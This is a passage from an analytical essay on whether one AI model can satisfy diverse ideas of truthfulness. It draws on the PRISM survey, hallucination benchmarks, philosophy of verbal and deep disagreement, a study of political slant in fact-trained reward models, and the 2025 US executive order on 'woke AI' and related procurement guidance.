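Many participants attached conditions to their wishes. For example, they wanted a model never to sound human "unless otherwise asked", or to avoid abusive language "unless expressly requested". They also wanted one manner for work and another for storytelling, and often a stricter one for children. The question had suggested work and storytelling as examples, so the frequency of that distinction is weak evidence that participants would have raised it unprompted. The exceptions for explicit requests look more spontaneous.

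Other wishes were absolute. No model could, in every conversation, satisfy both the participant who wanted it to "never refuse to discuss a certain topic" and the one who wanted it never to recommend anything unfair or illegal.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that choices between two answers are unlikely to capture such conditions. This is plainly right for a single choice, because a rater who rejects a swearing chatbot does not reveal whether they would accept one on request. It is less clear for many choices, because the reward model scores an answer together with its prompt and could learn from enough examples that abuse is welcome in a villain's dialogue but not elsewhere. However, the model would have to infer a rule that participants could write down in a few words, and training would still pool the choices of raters who disagree about the exceptions.

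### Who asked for what

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also used regressions to compare groups, controlling for the other recorded characteristics. Participants with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness, while those from Latin America were about 13 points less likely. Participants from Germanic Europe were about 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, the code for weighing evidence carefully. Men were about 12 points less likely to ask for kindness and friendliness.

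Men who mentioned guardrails were also more critical of them. They were about 26 percentage points less likely to be in favour if mixed replies count as criticism. The gap fell to 21 points when mixed replies were left out, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

These differences are modest, and their margins of error are wide. The gap for Latin America could be anywhere from 3 to 23 points. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no hypotheses in advance and rightly call the analysis exploratory. They ran 16 regressions, most with 20 or more coefficients, so at the usual 5% threshold chance would produce roughly one apparently significant result in each. They also used the same replies to simplify the list of characteristics and then to test them, which makes the results look firmer than they are. People within any one group differ from each other much more than the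 groups do, so a developer who knew that someone had a doctorate could infer little about whether that person wants expert consensus or all sides.

### Mentioning a value and agreeing with it

A 40-word reply records what comes to mind first. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge that people may leave out qualities they take for granted and may mention others because of recent news or a recent bad experience. In late 2023, for example, people often complained that chatbots made up facts. So the 51% who didn't ask for truthfulness may still care about it, and the 89% who didn't mention guardrails may have firm views on them.

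Participants in the same PRISM survey also used a slider to rate their agreement that various qualities were important, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). One statement read "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, with little variation between participants. This suggests that almost everyone wants a factual model, and that the 49% figure measures how many thought to mention factuality.

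Participants also used a slider to rate the importance of value alignment itself, which the open question did not ask about directly. The average rating was 54, close to the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 26, compared with about 15 for factuality. Some participants thought value alignment mattered a great deal, some thought it hardly mattered, and many were in between. So people disagree about how important it is to match a model to values, as well as about which values to match. A developer who gave every user a model with their own outlook would be giving a good part of this sample something they did not ask for.

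The general principles people state in either format are a poor guide to what will seem important when they read a particular answer. After each opening exchange, participants chose among answers from up to four models, and later rated how much factuality, fluency and other qualities had influenced the choice. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these ratings and the sliders. The particular conversation, the models on offer or the design of the task might explain the mismatch.

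### What people did in conversation

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale compared the wish for truth with 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations. Most were not about facts. People asked for recipes and travel tips, talked about their feelings, or discussed politics and morals. This partly reflects the study's design, since Kirk and colleagues asked participants to spend a third of their conversations on their values and another third on controversial subjects.

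Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error. The researchers spent up to 30 minutes on each claim and treated it as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source. Most errors were plausible, such as figures that were slightly off or invented book titles attributed to real authors. Two concerned health, including an underestimate of deaths in pregnancy in the United States. Some wrong statistics had also appeared in reputable places such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, so asking for reliable sources would not have prevented them.

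Twelve responses are too few for a reliable error rate. Errors in nine of them are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 91%, and the models date from 2023. The users' reactions are more informative than the percentage. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes, but an expert on Italian comics kept testing a model until it invented something. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, received correct replies and dismissed them as propaganda.

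If these users' choices had trained a reward model, the two who picked the worst answers would have rewarded errors they probably hadn't noticed, much as Bai and colleagues' raters did. The person who asked about vaccines would have penalised true statements for coming from a distrusted source. Only this last case involves a disagreement about what counts as evidence. Better fact-checking tools would help the first two users but might not help the third.

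### Does hallucination show that developers are missing what people want?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that users clearly demand accuracy, yet well-funded models still hallucinate at high rates, which suggests that current methods fail to identify people's actual preferences. Tests from the autumn of 2026 can be used to check their premise, and the results complicate their inference.

The tests come from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of factual recall, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers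 divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it answered partly or declined. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers are false.

On the revised questions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed 4% of the time when it should have admitted ignorance, and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rate was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. So the premise holds for several of the best models but not all of them, and Google's results show that a leading developer can build a model that rarely guesses.

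A model that guesses less may also get fewer answers right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares two models on the older set of questions. Argon got 50% right with a hallucination rate of 15%, and GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. That means Argon was wrong on about 7.5% of all questions and Astra on about 19%. The benchmark's overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which put the two almost level, at 42 and 43.

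Whether Argon or Astra is more truthful depends on what a person wanted. Someone who wrote "don't make one up" should prefer Argon. Someone who asked only for correct facts could reasonably choose Astra, which supplied more of them. A model with more knowledge can supply more correct facts and also make up less. But at any given level of knowledge, a developer has to decide how readily the model should guess, and the general demand for accuracy doesn't settle that.

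A high rate is therefore weak evidence that a developer has misread its users. The company may understand them and accept more guessing in return for more right answers, or it may lack a good way to train the model to guess less. Artificial Analysis tests finished models and does not compare how companies trained them, so its figures can't show whether preference data explains the difference between 4% and 59%.

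Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite more relevant evidence from Luo and colleagues, who found that pretrained models are well calibrated and that post-training makes them less so. A model is well calibrated when its confidence in an answer matches how often it is right. If the finding is correct, something in post-training works against a wish that many PRISM participants expressed. Raters who all wanted the same kind of truth but couldn't spot a confident error would also teach a model to be overconfident, so pooling the preferences of people who disagree isn't necessarily the cause.

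## Does "truthfulness" hide different ideas of knowledge?

People who asked for truthfulness in the PRISM survey described it in different ways, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale take this as evidence against the pursuit of a single aligned model. They don't set out their reasoning in steps, but it amounts to something like this:

1. People who ask for truthfulness mean different things by it.
2. Those meanings call for incompatible answers.
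3. A single score pooled from everyone's judgments cannot keep incompatible demands.
4. So no single model satisfies everyone who asks for truthfulness.

The survey and a few examples are enough to test the first two premises, but premise 3 is about pooling and needs some mathematics. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale are cautious about premise 2 and call the underlying ideas of knowledge only "potentially incompatible".

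The caution matters because "incompatible" is much stronger than "different". Let $A_i(x)$ be the set of answers to prompt $x$ that person $i$ would accept as truthful. Two people's sets can differ a great deal and still overlap. Their demands conflict on that prompt only if

$$A_1(x) \cap A_2(x) = \varnothing$$

which means that no answer exists that both would accept. Someone who insists on citations and someone who doesn't care about them have different sets, but a correct answer with good citations belongs to both. Training might still miss the shared answer if raters happen to like another one better. That would be a failure of the training, though, and not proof that the two people wanted incompatible things.

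### Four things to disagree about

One person may think that a claim is true if it fits the facts, whatever anyone believes, while another thinks that a claim can be true for one community and false for another. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale see a possible hint of the second view in requests to hear "all sides", but they also offer a simpler explanation, that participants suspect interested parties of pushing their own interpretations. Jurors listen to both sides for the same reason, while assuming that the defendant either did it or didn't. None of the replies they quote clearly shows that its writer holds the second view.

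Far more of the replies concern whom or what to trust. A person who relies on expert consensus and a person who wants to see the peer-reviewed study can share the same idea of truth but accept different grounds for a claim. In this survey, "epistemological basis" mostly refers to those grounds.

People also disagree about how to present a contested question. Two economists with the same beliefs about rent control might write different answers for a student, one opening with a verdict and the other only describing the positions.

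Finally, participants disagree about how truth ranks against courtesy or safety. Those who wanted the truth even if "it hurts" were ranking it above courtesy, not proposing a theory of knowledge. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the division over guardrails as "ultimately moral, not empirical", so more evidence about the world would do little to end it. They also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training a model to be warmer made it less accurate, so a user who asked for both may have to accept less of one.

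### Four prompts

The table's columns are the four demands that participants made when they said more than "be factual". The four questions, chosen for this report, range from settled to taboo and show where the demands lead to the same answer and where they don't.

| Prompt | Reliable sources | All sides | Checked procedures | Unpopular views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many electors choose the American president? | 538, citing an official page | 538 | 538, from adding up the seats | 538 |
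| Are COVID-19 vaccines safe? | Yes for nearly everyone, with rare serious side effects | That verdict beside the objections, or both at equal weight | The same verdict, from trials and monitoring | Known risks stated frankly, or doubt about the verdict itself |
| Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs? | Economists disagree, and the size of the rise matters | The case for each view | Published studies point in different directions | Whichever view the user's own circle dislikes |
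| Do genes explain differences in average IQ scores between racial groups? | The evidence doesn't support this | That verdict beside the case its defenders make, or both at equal weight | No study has shown it | An open discussion, or the conclusion that they do |

The number of electors is the same under all four demands, and anyone can check it by adding 435 seats in the House of Representatives, 100 in the Senate and three electors for the District of Columbia. Only the presentation varies, and a short answer with a citation would suit everybody.

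Vaccine safety is a harder case. People who rely on health agencies and people who rely on trials should reach the same verdict, because the agencies base theirs largely on the trials and on later monitoring. A model could add the common objections and explain what investigators found about each, which should satisfy most people who want all sides. But giving the objections equal weight would mislead those who want the expert consensus. However, the participant who asked for "equal weight" was talking about "worldviews" and may have meant religion or politics rather than side effects.

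The demand for unpopular views is ambiguous here. Official sources report inflammation of the heart muscle after some of these vaccines, mostly in young men. A cautious model might play this down, but someone who wants it stated openly is asking for something the other three demands already require. The PRISM user who dismissed correct replies about these vaccines as propaganda, however, would presumably accept only an answer that cast doubt on their safety. A person who trusts the consensus would call that answer false, so the sets of answers the two would accept don't overlap. This is the clearest support for premise 2 in the study, though it comes from one conversation.

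People's demands on the model differ less over the minimum wage than over vaccines, because economists themselves disagree. Reporting what experts think therefore already means giving several sides, and so does reporting the peer-reviewed studies. A model could say that modest rises seem to have smaller effects on employment than large ones, describe the evidence for each view and admit the uncertainty. Some users would still want a single best estimate and others would rather form their own, but that difference concerns presentation, and a follow-up question would settle it. Whether the minimum wage *should* rise is a separate question, and people may disagree about it much more sharply.

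In the survey, one opponent of guardrails cited models' outputs on race and IQ as evidence of "obfuscation". A model can say openly that average scores have differed between groups, and that geneticists mostly reject a genetic explanation. It can also explain the common mistake of inferring the cause of a difference between groups from the causes of differences within them. If a gardener sows mixed seed from one bag in a rich field and a poor one, genes may explain much of the variation in height within each field, while the soil explains the difference in average height between the two.

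This answer would satisfy the person who complained if they objected to models that change the subject, but if they wanted the model to endorse the genetic explanation, no answer that respects the current evidence would satisfy them. Other participants might agree on every fact and still prefer that the model not discuss the matter at all. So this prompt combines a dispute about trust with one about how to weigh truth against possible harm.

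Premise 1 therefore holds, though people differ less about the nature of truth than the phrase "different definitions of truth" suggests. Premise 2 holds for some people on some prompts. It fails on the prompt about electors and mostly fails on the one about the minimum wage. It holds when someone rejects the sources that others rely on, someone wants equal weight given to claims with very unequal support, or one person wants an answer that another thinks the model should withhold.

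### Empty word, verbal agreement or deep disagreement?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that values such as truthfulness work as "empty signifiers", a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues brought the term into research on language models in *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023). On their account of Laclau, a *floating* signifier is a word whose meaning shifts with its context, while an *empty* signifier has no fixed meaning. They say this makes an empty signifier politically useful, because groups can rally behind the word while each gives it its own meaning, and whoever ends up defining it gains power.

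Kirk and colleagues criticised the vagueness of the word "alignment", which researchers had variously taken to mean matching a model to people's wants, intentions, goals or idealised preferences, or even preventing far-future catastrophe. Anyone collecting training data has to resolve that vagueness, because someone has to tell raters what to look for. Kirk and colleagues distinguish *prescriptive* projects, which impose one definition, from *descriptive* ones, which let raters use their own, as Anthropic's did in 2022. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, OpenAI gave raters a video and detailed instructions to make comparisons "as unambiguous as possible".

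The term "empty signifier" describes well how a developer can promise truthfulness to everyone and then decide privately what it requires, but it is a poor description of the word "truthfulness" itself. The word already rules out a great deal before anyone defines it further. For example, a reply that invents a book title is untruthful by every standard that participants described.

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers roughly defines a verbal dispute as one that arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to its side, then behind it. Once people distinguish the two senses, they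 have nothing left to argue about.

He also mentions the reverse case, in which people seem to agree on a sentence partly or wholly because they understand a key word differently. "The model should be truthful" could well be such a sentence. This case is closer to an "illusion of consensus" than the empty signifier is.

Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see what disagreement is left. One version replaces the word with numbered substitutes. Let "truthful₁" mean "in line with expert consensus" and "truthful₂" mean "fair to every side". Both parties can then agree that a standard reply about vaccines is truthful₁ and that a reply giving the objections equal weight is truthful₂. They may still disagree about which reply a model should give. If one party is the user who suspected propaganda, they would also disagree about whether the vaccines are safe. These disagreements are real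 because they remain without the word "truthful", so the parties' agreement about truthfulness may be partly verbal.

*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) points out that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. If the dispute about truthfulness is merely verbal, a developer could pick a definition, print it in the raters' instructions and move on. But Chalmers allows that some verbal questions have serious consequences, such as what counts as "murder" in a statute or "torture" in public debate. What counts as "truthful" in a rater's instructions also has serious consequences, since it affects which answers millions of people receive.

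People might instead be arguing over the proper use of a single, complicated idea. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagined a sport like skittles with no points and no judges. Each team bowls in its own style, one for speed, another for direction, another for swerve, and its supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. The supporters can argue about this forever, all with respectable reasons. He thought that "art", "democracy" and "Christian doctrine" worked similarly.

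Gallie set four main conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must be a term of praise for an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and what counts as the achievement must be open to revision as circumstances change. A truthful *answer* seems to meet these conditions. Its parts include accuracy, completeness, sourcing and admitting doubt, and participants weighted them differently. Chatbots have also raised new questions, such as whether an answer with an invented footnote is worse than one with no footnote.

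A fifth condition is that each side knows that others contest its use of the word and has some appreciation of their criteria. PRISM can't show this, because participants wrote their replies alone and never saw anyone else's. Gallie also answered the objection that the teams might be playing different games. He said they share a game if they all imitate the same admired model, such as one great team of the past. Nobody asked PRISM participants what they regard as a model of truthfulness. Taking an encyclopaedia, a good doctor or a fearless journalist as the model would lead to different rankings.

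Individual factual claims in an answer don't fit Gallie's pattern. He contrasts "This picture is a work of art" with "This picture is painted in oils". People can dispute whether the paint is oil or tempera while agreeing on what the words mean and on how to find out. Whether a vaccine damages the heart is the same kind of question.

Some people, though, don't agree on how to find out. The philosopher Robert Fogelin called this a deep disagreement in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005; first published in 1985). In an ordinary argument, such as one over which of two baseball players hit more triples last year, both parties accept a way of settling the matter, in this case the record book. If someone rejects record books altogether, there is little point in continuing. Fogelin holds that when such background principles clash, argument becomes impossible, because neither side can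 appeal to anything the other accepts. He takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined meeting people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and who wrote that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

A disagreement can be bitter or endless without being deep. One side may just be stubborn, which an impartial observer could establish. The person who called correct vaccine replies propaganda seems to reject the accepted way of settling the question, but might only distrust chatbots or governments and still believe a family doctor. A single conversation can't show which is true. Fogelin also thought that deep disagreement is uncommon and need not spread to every subject. He imagines a man who thinks conserving natural resources is impious because the Second Coming is near, but who may still be an expert on short-term leases. Similarly, someone who rejects official sources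 on vaccines might rely on them for train times.

Other philosophers dispute Fogelin's pessimism. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that even disagreements about fundamental principles can be resolved rationally. For example, both sides might come to see that they should suspend judgment. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, distinguishes two readings of Fogelin. The obstacle to resolution is the special nature of the principles on the first reading, and simply a lack of common ground on the second. On the second reading, most PRISM participants are well placed to argue productively. Those who want sources and those who want all sides presented both object to invented facts and hidden bias, and many in either group would want the model to admit doubt.

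Most of the survey's participants are therefore best described as agreeing partly in words only, while ranking the same few virtues differently, much as in Gallie's skittles example. Deep disagreement describes perhaps a handful of them. A developer can accommodate different rankings, for instance by asking users which they prefer, but deep disagreement forces the developer to decide whose standards of evidence to use.

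### Does one standard silence people?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that others have described the flattening of diverse preferences into one model as "epistemic violence". The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak made the phrase well known in the 1980s, when she wrote about how colonial rule discounted what colonised people knew. The philosopher Kristie Dotson later applied it to everyday conversation, arguing that listeners can fail to recognise a speaker as someone who knows things, and that speakers can hold back what they expect an audience not to understand. A rater who may only choose between two answers is in a slightly similar position, because they cannot say that both rely on the wrong authority.

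Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, uses the harsher word "epistemicide", meaning the destruction of a people's system of knowledge. He observes that a value such as honesty sounds impossible to oppose, but asks "Honest in what way?" In his view, companies start from Western moral philosophy and its search for universal rules. They turn these rules into explicit commands, and the firms that supply raters make workers apply them, sometimes by withholding pay. A community that uses a closed model through the company's servers cannot replace the resulting values with its own. He contrasts closed models with UlizaLlama, a version of Meta's open Llama 2 that Jacaranda Health trained further in Swahili for use in East Africa.

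Varshney's alternative draws on a distinction in Hindu thought between duties everyone shares, such as telling the truth, and duties that depend on a person's role and situation. A doctor may believe in truthfulness and still lie to a patient to prevent shock. The example challenges any universal rule of honesty, but it doesn't show that facts vary between communities, because the doctor knows the diagnosis and is deciding whether to tell the patient. Most of Varshney's case is similarly about values. It is more relevant to how truth ranks against kindness than to whether a vaccine is safe.

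Varshney expects the charge of relativism, that a model without universal rules would have no notion of right and wrong. He mainly responds by rejecting such worries as paternalistic, which will convince few people who have them. The distinction gives him a better reply, which is that the common duties remain and context determines how they apply.

A different argument for including minority views is that they make the results more accurate. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) applies this argument to RLHF, drawing on philosophers of science such as Helen Longino and Sandra Harding. People in different social positions notice different things, and they often recognise an assumption only when they see an alternative. Primatologists, for example, long explained social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males. The bias became apparent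 when more women entered the field and paid attention to female primates.

The example is a good one, but it supports having people with different backgrounds discuss a question more than it supports having them rate answers. The newcomers presented observations and their colleagues had to respond, whereas raters normally never meet. If one in ten raters had noticed the error about primates, a pooled score would have shown a 90% preference for the mistaken account. Barman and colleagues see this problem and want developers to examine disagreements rather than average them into a "pseudo consensus".

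They would not let racist or sexist values guide raters' instructions, and they suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a moral boundary. But Varshney sees the declaration as an example of the universalism he opposes. So even people who want more voices in training have not agreed on how to decide which ones to leave out.

### The case for a floor

A view can also be unpopular because it is false. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should stop treating aggregated preferences as the target and should train every model to meet a minimum standard that no preference can override. A model should be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that minimum, they want models to adapt freely to local conventions and to genuine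 differences in values, such as how much a family should weigh in a career decision.

They point out that public misconceptions are systematic. Typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated, and substantial minorities reject evolution or vaccine safety. A reward model trained on what feels right to such people would learn their errors. They add that faithfully representing every group's prejudices offers a choice of biases rather than removing bias.

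Some of their evidence on values is weaker. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, and they treat this as a preference that a model faithful to local values would reproduce. But the figure measures what respondents see around them, and many may detest the practice.

An obvious objection is that the floor is itself the product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that the floor is distinctive because each part is judged against something other than approval: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own estimate of what is true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. A developer can test accuracy by checking forecasts against events, whoever wrote the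 forecasts.

This reply is strong for the electors and for vaccines but weaker elsewhere. There is a fact about how a higher minimum wage affects employment, but economists interpret the evidence differently. Kazeev and Phan accept that competence depends on which outcome counts. They would let the user's goal decide, and treat disputes about the goal as legitimate differences in values. The floor also openly favours PRISM participants who trust checked procedures over those who want equal weight for every worldview.

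The two camps conflict most directly over the doctor's lie. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint that can't be weighed against other considerations, so a model may not deceive a patient even when the deception would help. They would still let it choose emphasis, framing and timing, as an honest clinician does. They also distinguish omission from false assertion. European law lets people have some search results about themselves removed, and a model can comply by leaving the material out and, where the law allows, saying that it has done so. By the same reasoning, a model could decline to discuss race and IQ, but it could not honestly claim that average scores have never differed.

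Critics of a single standard can fairly answer that the people who maintain the benchmarks have blind spots, and that outsiders often find them. Defenders of the floor can answer that the primatologists won their argument by pointing to animals anyone could watch. Without a standard of accuracy that didn't depend on the majority's approval, their colleagues could have dismissed them as a minority with a different perspective. These replies are fairly compatible, because outsiders need both a way to challenge the accepted account and a standard under which their evidence counts.

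Accepting a floor of accuracy weakens the argument about single models in some cases. The PRISM user who wanted vaccines declared unsafe would still be unsatisfied, and premise 4 would remain true. But satisfying this user would require the model to say something false, which is the one thing everyone who asked for truthfulness can be taken to have ruled out. The floor doesn't help in choosing between a verdict on the minimum wage and a survey of the evidence, or between a blunt answer and a gentle one, because an accurate model could give either.

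## Training on facts alone, and the demand for political neutrality

If most people can accept accuracy as a minimum standard, a developer might try to keep raters' opinions and politics out by training the reward model only on plainly true and false statements, such as ones about chemistry. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried this on a small scale in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Their reward models still tended to score left-leaning political statements slightly above right-leaning ones.

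The team was following up on an earlier finding that pretrained models lean somewhat right and shift left during post-training. Developers usually train for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was unclear which goal caused the shift. Training for truthfulness alone would show whether that goal contributed.

### Twelve reward models trained on facts

The experiment used four collections of facts. SciQ covers science, FEVER has claims from Wikipedia about people, places and things, and TruthfulQA has questions designed to elicit false answers from language models. The team had GPT-4 and Gemini write the fourth, a set of 4,000 simple true and false statements. It then paired true statements with false ones, so that the reward model learned to score the true statement higher, just as it would normally learn to score a rater's preferred response higher.

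The team built the reward models from Pythia, a family of language models with publicly documented training data, in sizes of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each of the 12 combinations of three sizes and four collections five times, on different portions of the data.

For the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. One pair contrasts a call for more regulation to protect consumers and the environment with "Reduce regulations on businesses to promote innovation and economic growth".

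Left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually showed a wider gap. If each combination were a coin toss, at least 11 would favour the left only about 0.3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because the combinations aren't independent. The Pythia models learned from much the same pretraining text, and the team used the same political statements throughout.

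### How large the slant was

Fulay and colleagues also scored the statements with three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three favoured left-leaning statements much more strongly than the models trained on facts did. In a regression that allowed for differences between models and topics, the main effect of a statement's political lean was −0.52 for these three models and −0.05 for the ones trained on facts, where negative numbers mean higher scores for left-leaning statements.

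If both numbers are Bradley-Terry gaps, a gap of 0.05 means preferring the left-leaning statement 51% of the time, and a gap of 0.52 means preferring it 63%. Reinforcement learning can magnify either preference. With the weak penalty from the wine example ($\beta = 0.1$), a model that initially favoured neither statement would come to favour the left-leaning one by about 62 to 38 in the first case and by more than 170 to 1 in the second.

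The tenfold difference is less reliable than it appears because the two groups of reward models may score on different scales. A model trained briefly on a small dataset may give all sentences similar scores, which would shrink both its political gap and its gap between true and false sentences. Dividing the political gap by the true-false gap would give a better comparison.

The slant also varied by topic. Adding the regression's adjustment for each topic to the main effect gives these gaps:

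| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The preference-trained models favoured the right on only one of the regression's 15 listed topics, taxation. The fact-trained models favoured the right on five, though all of those gaps except the one on the death penalty were close to zero. Training on facts therefore produced a slight overall political lean that varied by topic, while training on preferences produced a more consistent one.

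### Where the slant might come from

Political content in the training data could have caused the slant, so the team searched for it with keywords and by hand. They found some in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other collections. SciQ, for example, had 35 items about climate change. The team removed this material before training the models described above, which still showed the slant.

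Another possible explanation was wording. If false statements contain "not" more often, and right-leaning statements do too, a reward model could learn to penalize the word rather than the falsehood. To check, the researchers trained a much simpler program that uses only runs of up to three words. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, this program showed a similar political slant, so wording is the most likely explanation there. On the other three collections, its results were not clearly related to those of the reward models.

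That leaves at least three possibilities. One is that the models picked up associations in pretraining. If science writing and left-leaning opinion often appear in the same publications, a reward model that learns to favour text resembling a science lesson may also favour those opinions. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on models with different pretraining data.

Another possible explanation is that true facts support left-leaning positions more often, at least on these topics. If so, the gap should be widest where the science is clearest. But the fact-trained models' gap on climate change is close to the main effect, and their widest gap is on labour unions, which science questions and encyclopaedia entries cover little. This makes the explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because removing the climate items may have hidden part of the effect.

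The test statements may also be unbalanced. When the team had another language model classify them, it gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81% of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only 65% of being conservative. Some pairs also aren't real opposites. For example, both statements could be true in the pair that matches a left-leaning prediction that investment in clean energy will create jobs with the right-leaning claim that "Government subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayer money".

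Many of the statements, such as those on whether abortion should be legal, aren't factual claims. A reward model couldn't learn how to judge them from science questions, so any score it gives them is a by-product of training for another purpose. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can acquire a political slant from material with almost no politics in it, but not that truth is left-wing. That slant is a practical problem for anyone who hoped that factual data would be neutral by default.

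The AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff questions whether such a slant is a problem. In a passage quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*, he complains that research on political bias consistently treats left-leaning tendencies as a risk. He thinks such researchers are arguing against alignment itself, because they encourage violations of the "helpful, honest and harmless" standard. His argument has some force for the preference-trained models, since a developer who wants a model to avoid demeaning people has made a moral choice that fits some political positions better than others. It has less force for the fact-trained models, because nobody trained them to be harmless, and honesty justifies scoring a sentence about unions higher only if the sentence is true.

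Facts alone also wouldn't settle the dispute about guardrails, since both answers about wine and ibuprofen are accurate.

### The order on "woke AI"

The United States government nevertheless wants its suppliers to deliver both truthfulness and neutrality. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July, sets these as two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy.

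*Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

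The rule on developers covers only what they do "intentionally". Nobody meant to give the fact-trained reward models a political slant, so a model with that kind of slant arguably complies. Correcting the slant would be intentional, and a critic could call the correction an ideological judgment. The rule also exempts judgments that users can see, so a developer could keep some value-laden instructions by publishing them.

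For several months it was unclear how a company could comply, as Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted in October. On 11 December, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued guidance in Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It repeats both definitions but leaves out the words "such as DEI". New contracts for language models must include the principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. National security systems are exempt, though the office encourages agencies to apply the principles there.

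In practice, a supplier mostly has to hand over documents. Every supplier provides the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more can ask how the developer trained for factual accuracy, which outputs the filters block, and what instructions the model has for questions where information is contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". It can also ask for the results of political bias tests. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

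But the guidance sets no pass mark and doesn't list which views count as dogma, so each agency has to judge for itself. Vought recognises that the principles matter more in some uses than others. He says, for example, that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

The policy was still in force in the autumn of 2026, and agencies were extending it. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, had drafted its own AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency then made some of the changes industry groups had requested. The new language was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to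 set AI-specific acquisition rules*). A day later the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory. The memo also includes contract templates that each part of the department can adapt to the risks of a purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The December guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

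### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure neutrality

The two companies test different things, and neither test is mainly about facts.

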